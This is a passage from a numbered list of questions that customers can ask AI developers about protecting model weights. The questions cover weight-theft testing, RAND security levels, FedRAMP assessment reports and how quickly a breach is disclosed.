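7. **Has anyone outside the company tried to steal the weights as a test, and what happened?** Testers who attacked only the federal service have not answered this.
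8. **Which attackers are your defenses meant to stop, and who has checked?** An answer in terms of RAND's levels is easier to compare with other developers' answers than a list of certificates.
9. **When did an assessor last examine the service, and may we read the report and the list of accepted weaknesses?** If the developer says no, the reader has only the label.
10. **If someone stole the weights but no customer data, whom would you tell, and how soon?** FedRAMP's rules may not require the developer to tell anyone, so a customer who wants to know should get the promise in writing.
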